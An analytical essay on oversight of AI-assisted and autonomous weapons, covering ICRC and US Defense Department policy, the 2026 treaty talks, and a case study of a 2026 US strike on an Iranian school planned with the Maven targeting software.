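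Limits set before a mission don't require a human to respond during it. A commander might allow a weapon to attack only warship radars, inside a marked area of sea, for two hours. These limits still apply if the enemy jams the radio link, whereas a rule requiring human approval would stop the weapon altogether. But the commander has to foresee what might enter the area, and the weapon has to recognise a radar correctly.

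Audits happen too late to save the victims of an attack, but they can show whether the software's confidence is justified. If it is not, an army can withdraw the software's authority, though this may take a long time. Suppose one strike in 20 is bad and the army withdraws authority after the third confirmed case. On average, that takes 60 strikes if investigators find every bad one. If they find only a third, it takes 180 strikes, nine of them bad.

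American oversight does not look ready for this. In a 2026 survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, three of ten officials working on Pentagon AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten projects had requirements that did not match the department's guidelines. The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Still, the Pentagon would need to fill those posts before it could rely on withdrawing authority in time.

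Limits, human review and audits work better together. Limits can keep a weapon away from places where a mistake would be disastrous, a reviewer can then judge a manageable number of proposals, and audits can test both. Software that represents uncertainty about its objective would still be useful, since it could hold fire on doubtful targets and show the reviewer the source of the doubt, but it should not be able to waive the reviewer's approval.

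### What the law leaves to people

The ICRC restated in the March 2026 version of its paper that people cannot delegate the legal judgement on an attack to a machine. Software that requests approval only when its confidence is low conflicts with this position, because the software then determines which attacks a person judges. Under the ICRC's definition, a strike the software makes without requesting approval is an autonomous attack. Requiring approval for every strike fits the ICRC's position better, but a reviewer who approves a strike after a glance has hardly made a legal judgement.

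Learning during a mission raises a second objection. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and it cites as an example machine learning that alters a weapon after activation. A weapon that revised its estimate of the commander's values after every answer could easily fall under that ban. Engineers could avoid this by storing the answers and installing updated software between missions, after testing.

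The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. It would limit the targets, duration, area and scale of other autonomous weapons, confine them to places without civilians, and require a human supervisor who can intervene in time. A weapon outside those limits would be unacceptable however much weight its objective gave to civilian lives, whether that weight was learned or written by hand.

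American policy is looser. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" in that rule or require a person to approve each strike. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. This requirement does not depend on whether the weapon calculates a benefit from asking.

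Most of the human approval in the directive comes much earlier. Senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The weapon needs another review if a substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment takes it outside the earlier approval. This requirement could apply to a weapon that keeps learning. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised ones that fire at objects such as missiles to defend bases and crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks.

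The directive applies only to weapon systems, which could leave out much decision-support software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then cover such software.

The Pentagon official in charge of the directive's 2023 revision told Breaking Defense and other reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

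The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should change, so the 2023 wording may since have been replaced. The memorandum calls for AI that is "steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It also orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system on which the military depends, which would leave that power with the government alone.

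### The 2026 Review Conference

States disagree about whether these limits need a new treaty. Some governments think existing humanitarian law is enough because it already covers every weapon, as the ICRC accepts. States can also apply it through detailed policies like the American directive, which they can revise as the technology changes. But a government can loosen its own directive at any time. Existing law forbids excessive harm but does not settle whether a person must approve each strike, so two armies could both claim to follow it while giving their reviewers very different powers.

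The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has protocols restricting weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews, gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to one was "still open". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately.

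The month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block what most members want. Anews reported that the United States and Russia were among the military powers said to have opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028, and are to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028. If the convention stays deadlocked, supporters of a treaty could try to negotiate one through the General Assembly, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots proposed before the conference.

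## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The site had passed through several stages of review, and humans had approved the strike. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry by late November, so the fullest accounts of the causes come from officials who spoke anonymously.

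### How many people died

Sources disagree on how many people the strike killed. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), by Bloomberg reporters in the Los Angeles Times, gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission on Iran also gives more than 150, about 120 of them children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Early American reports gave higher figures. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 dead, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175. Iranian state media reported 168.

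The monitoring group Airwars spent months searching public sources to record the victims' names and ages. Its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100, which is consistent with all of these totals.

### How a school stayed on a target list

The building once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. CNN's review of satellite images, quoted in The New American's *U.S. Probe*, found that the building and the base were part of a single compound in 2013. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and used social media, according to Military Times.

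The base was still there, less than 100 yards from the school. In May, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, said the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). The UN mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that at least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody corrected its entry, so the database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility.

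The images used for the strike were seven years old, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the walls and the playground were already there, so the age of the images alone doesn't explain the mistake. Someone looking closely at them might have seen a school, but the database listed the site as a naval building, which is what reviewers would have expected to see.

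In late February, the Pentagon wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list. Staff had only days to assess the more than 1,000 targets that US forces hit in the first 24 hours. The military can check the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone at Centcom requested it.

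### What Maven and Claude did

Centcom planned the strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 data sources, including satellite images and intelligence reports, and lets staff choose targets and match weapons to them in one program. Officials involved in the inquiry said Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

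Maven also contained Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Reports of Claude's role differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), in Semafor, says Claude scanned and summarised documents. Military Times says it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes, and The Decoder says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these reports establishes what, if anything, Claude did with the entry for Minab.

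If a model drafted legal justifications, that use deserves the most attention. Given a database entry that wrongly listed a site as a naval facility, a model could write a well-reasoned legal argument for attacking it. A lawyer would find no fault in the reasoning, and the document would look like a legal check even though it repeated the database's error.

Maven probably did not find the site. Albergotti's sources thought the compound would have come from a list the US had built over decades. Bloomberg's sources said the site went into Maven with other potential targets and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Both accounts can be true. If they are, the software may have affected how soon the US attacked the school and how much time people had to examine it, but the site had been misclassified before it went into Maven.

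### Who was to blame

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the mistake on the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. They said AI probably wouldn't have made it, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

The officials who described the inquiry in the Los Angeles Times agreed that the intelligence was out of date, but they also blamed overreliance on AI. Some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, though the officials did not know why the staff expected this.

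Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

Palantir may well be right about the contract, but the safety problem remains. If staff believed the software was checking the data, they had less reason to check it themselves, and such a false belief can cause a death even if the code has no faults. The problem goes beyond automation bias, because staff seem to have trusted Maven to perform a check that nobody had assigned to it.

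After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some. This suggests such a check was technically feasible, though it doesn't prove it would have caught the error at Minab.

The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. Human error explains why the database was wrong, and overreliance on Maven may help explain why nobody noticed. The second claim is less secure because it depends on anonymous descriptions of an unpublished report. However, those descriptions come from people who worked on the inquiry, whereas Albergotti's article appeared less than three weeks after the strike.

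### The staff who might have checked

The Pentagon had expanded its civilian-protection teams after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. The teams mapped where civilians lived, assessed whether any were present and suggested less dangerous ways to attack, among other work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge of the cuts said that several teams lost about 90 per cent of their staff, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one.

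Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of the planning. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine.

The cuts could have made even basic checks much slower. At 20 minutes each, checking 1,000 sites would take ten people working eight hours a day roughly four days, and one person about 42. A full review would take much longer than 20 minutes, so even the old team would have had to choose which sites to examine. The officials were also unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. A reviewer who used only the target database would have seen the same wrong entry as everyone else.

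### The UN finding and the American response

The UN mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report, says the mission found that the school was the intended point of impact. On that finding, the children's deaths were not incidental harm from an attack on the base. The failure was one of distinction, so the question of how many deaths would be proportionate did not arise.

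According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said the US did not adequately verify intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site before acting on it. The mission called this worse than negligence because the US was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly.

The finding on verification is well supported, because signs of the school were visible in satellite images and online. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Recklessness is harder to establish because it depends on what the planners knew. If they were as confident as the officials say, they may not have been aware of a substantial risk. Internal records might settle this, but the Pentagon has not published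 them.

The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, as a source of "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The findings are not legally binding.

The US has not publicly accepted responsibility, although officials knew early on that American forces had probably carried out the strike. According to CNN's sources, as reported in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), two phases of damage assessment confirmed this within a week. The Pentagon never authorised the third phase, which was meant to identify the causes, but it opened a separate formal investigation in March. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. In July he said, "I don't think anybody's going to ever be able to say what happened there."

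In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg report, said senior officials intended to withhold the findings until at least after the elections. For months, officials had described the investigation as nearly complete. The House and Senate were each considering a defence bill that would force the Pentagon to release the report, at least to Congress. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site relaying an article in The Atlantic, said the US had still not given a cause for the strike.

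### A weight multiplied by zero

If a database lists a school as a naval building with no civilians in it, the expected harm *H* in the reward *M* − λ*H* is zero, leaving only the military advantage *M*. Software that had learned the correct weight λ on civilian life would therefore still have approved the strike.

The other designs would have done no better with the same data. A constraint against attacking schools applies only to buildings the software classifies as schools. The legal presumption that a school is civilian applies only when there is doubt, and the reviewers apparently had none. If the software had needed approval, it would have come from people who trusted the same entry.

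The weight λ does matter once the software allows for an entry being wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that a naval building is worth 50 points, λ is 2, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the building is now a school with 150 people inside, which would be worth no points to destroy. Striking at once is worth 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 2 × 150 = 43 points, so the software would still strike if the only alternative were not striking at all. But a reliable check would avoid an expected loss of 0.02 × 2 × 150 = 6 points, so the software should check first unless the delay would lose more than that.

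If λ were 4, the check would be worth 12 points. If the software treated the database as certain, the check would be worth nothing at any λ. A good weight on civilian life can therefore make software look for civilians, but only if someone has also given it a realistic estimate of how often its data are wrong.

An army could estimate this error rate with fairly little work by picking 200 entries at random from its target list, checking each site against new images and local sources, and counting the mistakes. Four mistakes would suggest an error rate of about 2 per cent, or 20 wrongly listed sites among 1,000 targets. The rate would probably be higher for entries that nobody had updated for years.

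### What would have helped

The most direct remedy was a fresh check of the building. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. An objective can reward verification, but the measure must be chosen carefully. If software or staff earned credit for each completed review, the repeated reviews of the Minab building would have scored well. It would be better to reward them for finding errors that testers had planted in the database, or to credit only evidence newer than the existing entry.

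Linking the databases could have shown the planners the analyst's 2019 note. Linking them is mainly a job for officials and engineers, because no reward can train software to use a note it cannot access. A rule could, however, block a strike until the software has searched every relevant database.

Change detection, in which software compares old and new images of a site, suits a learned objective much better, because trainers can check whether a wall has appeared far more easily than they can label fighters. Albergotti's sources said the military already had such software but normally used it only when a human reviewer noticed something odd and asked for it. Running it on every target would remove the need for a reviewer to notice something first.

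False alarms would add work, but probably a tolerable amount. Suppose 10 of 1,000 military sites have become civilian, and the software flags nine of them along with 5 per cent of the rest. People would have to examine about 59 sites. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 20 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 1,000. They would still miss one civilian site. Real performance could be worse, since Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts.

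All of these checks take time. Designers often penalise delay, which makes sense for a rocket launcher that may drive away but less sense for a building. They could set a low delay penalty for fixed targets, so that the software would recommend confirmed sites for the first day and leave doubtful ones until someone had checked them. Commanders would lose some surprise, which might matter for a few targets.

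However, the software could not have changed the order for an overwhelming attack, and the way an army measures success can discourage patience. According to The Atlantic, as relayed by 72news.ru, the Pentagon reported on the war mainly in figures, such as 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks. An objective that rewarded the number of targets hit would have given a strike on the school the same credit as a strike on a real naval headquarters.
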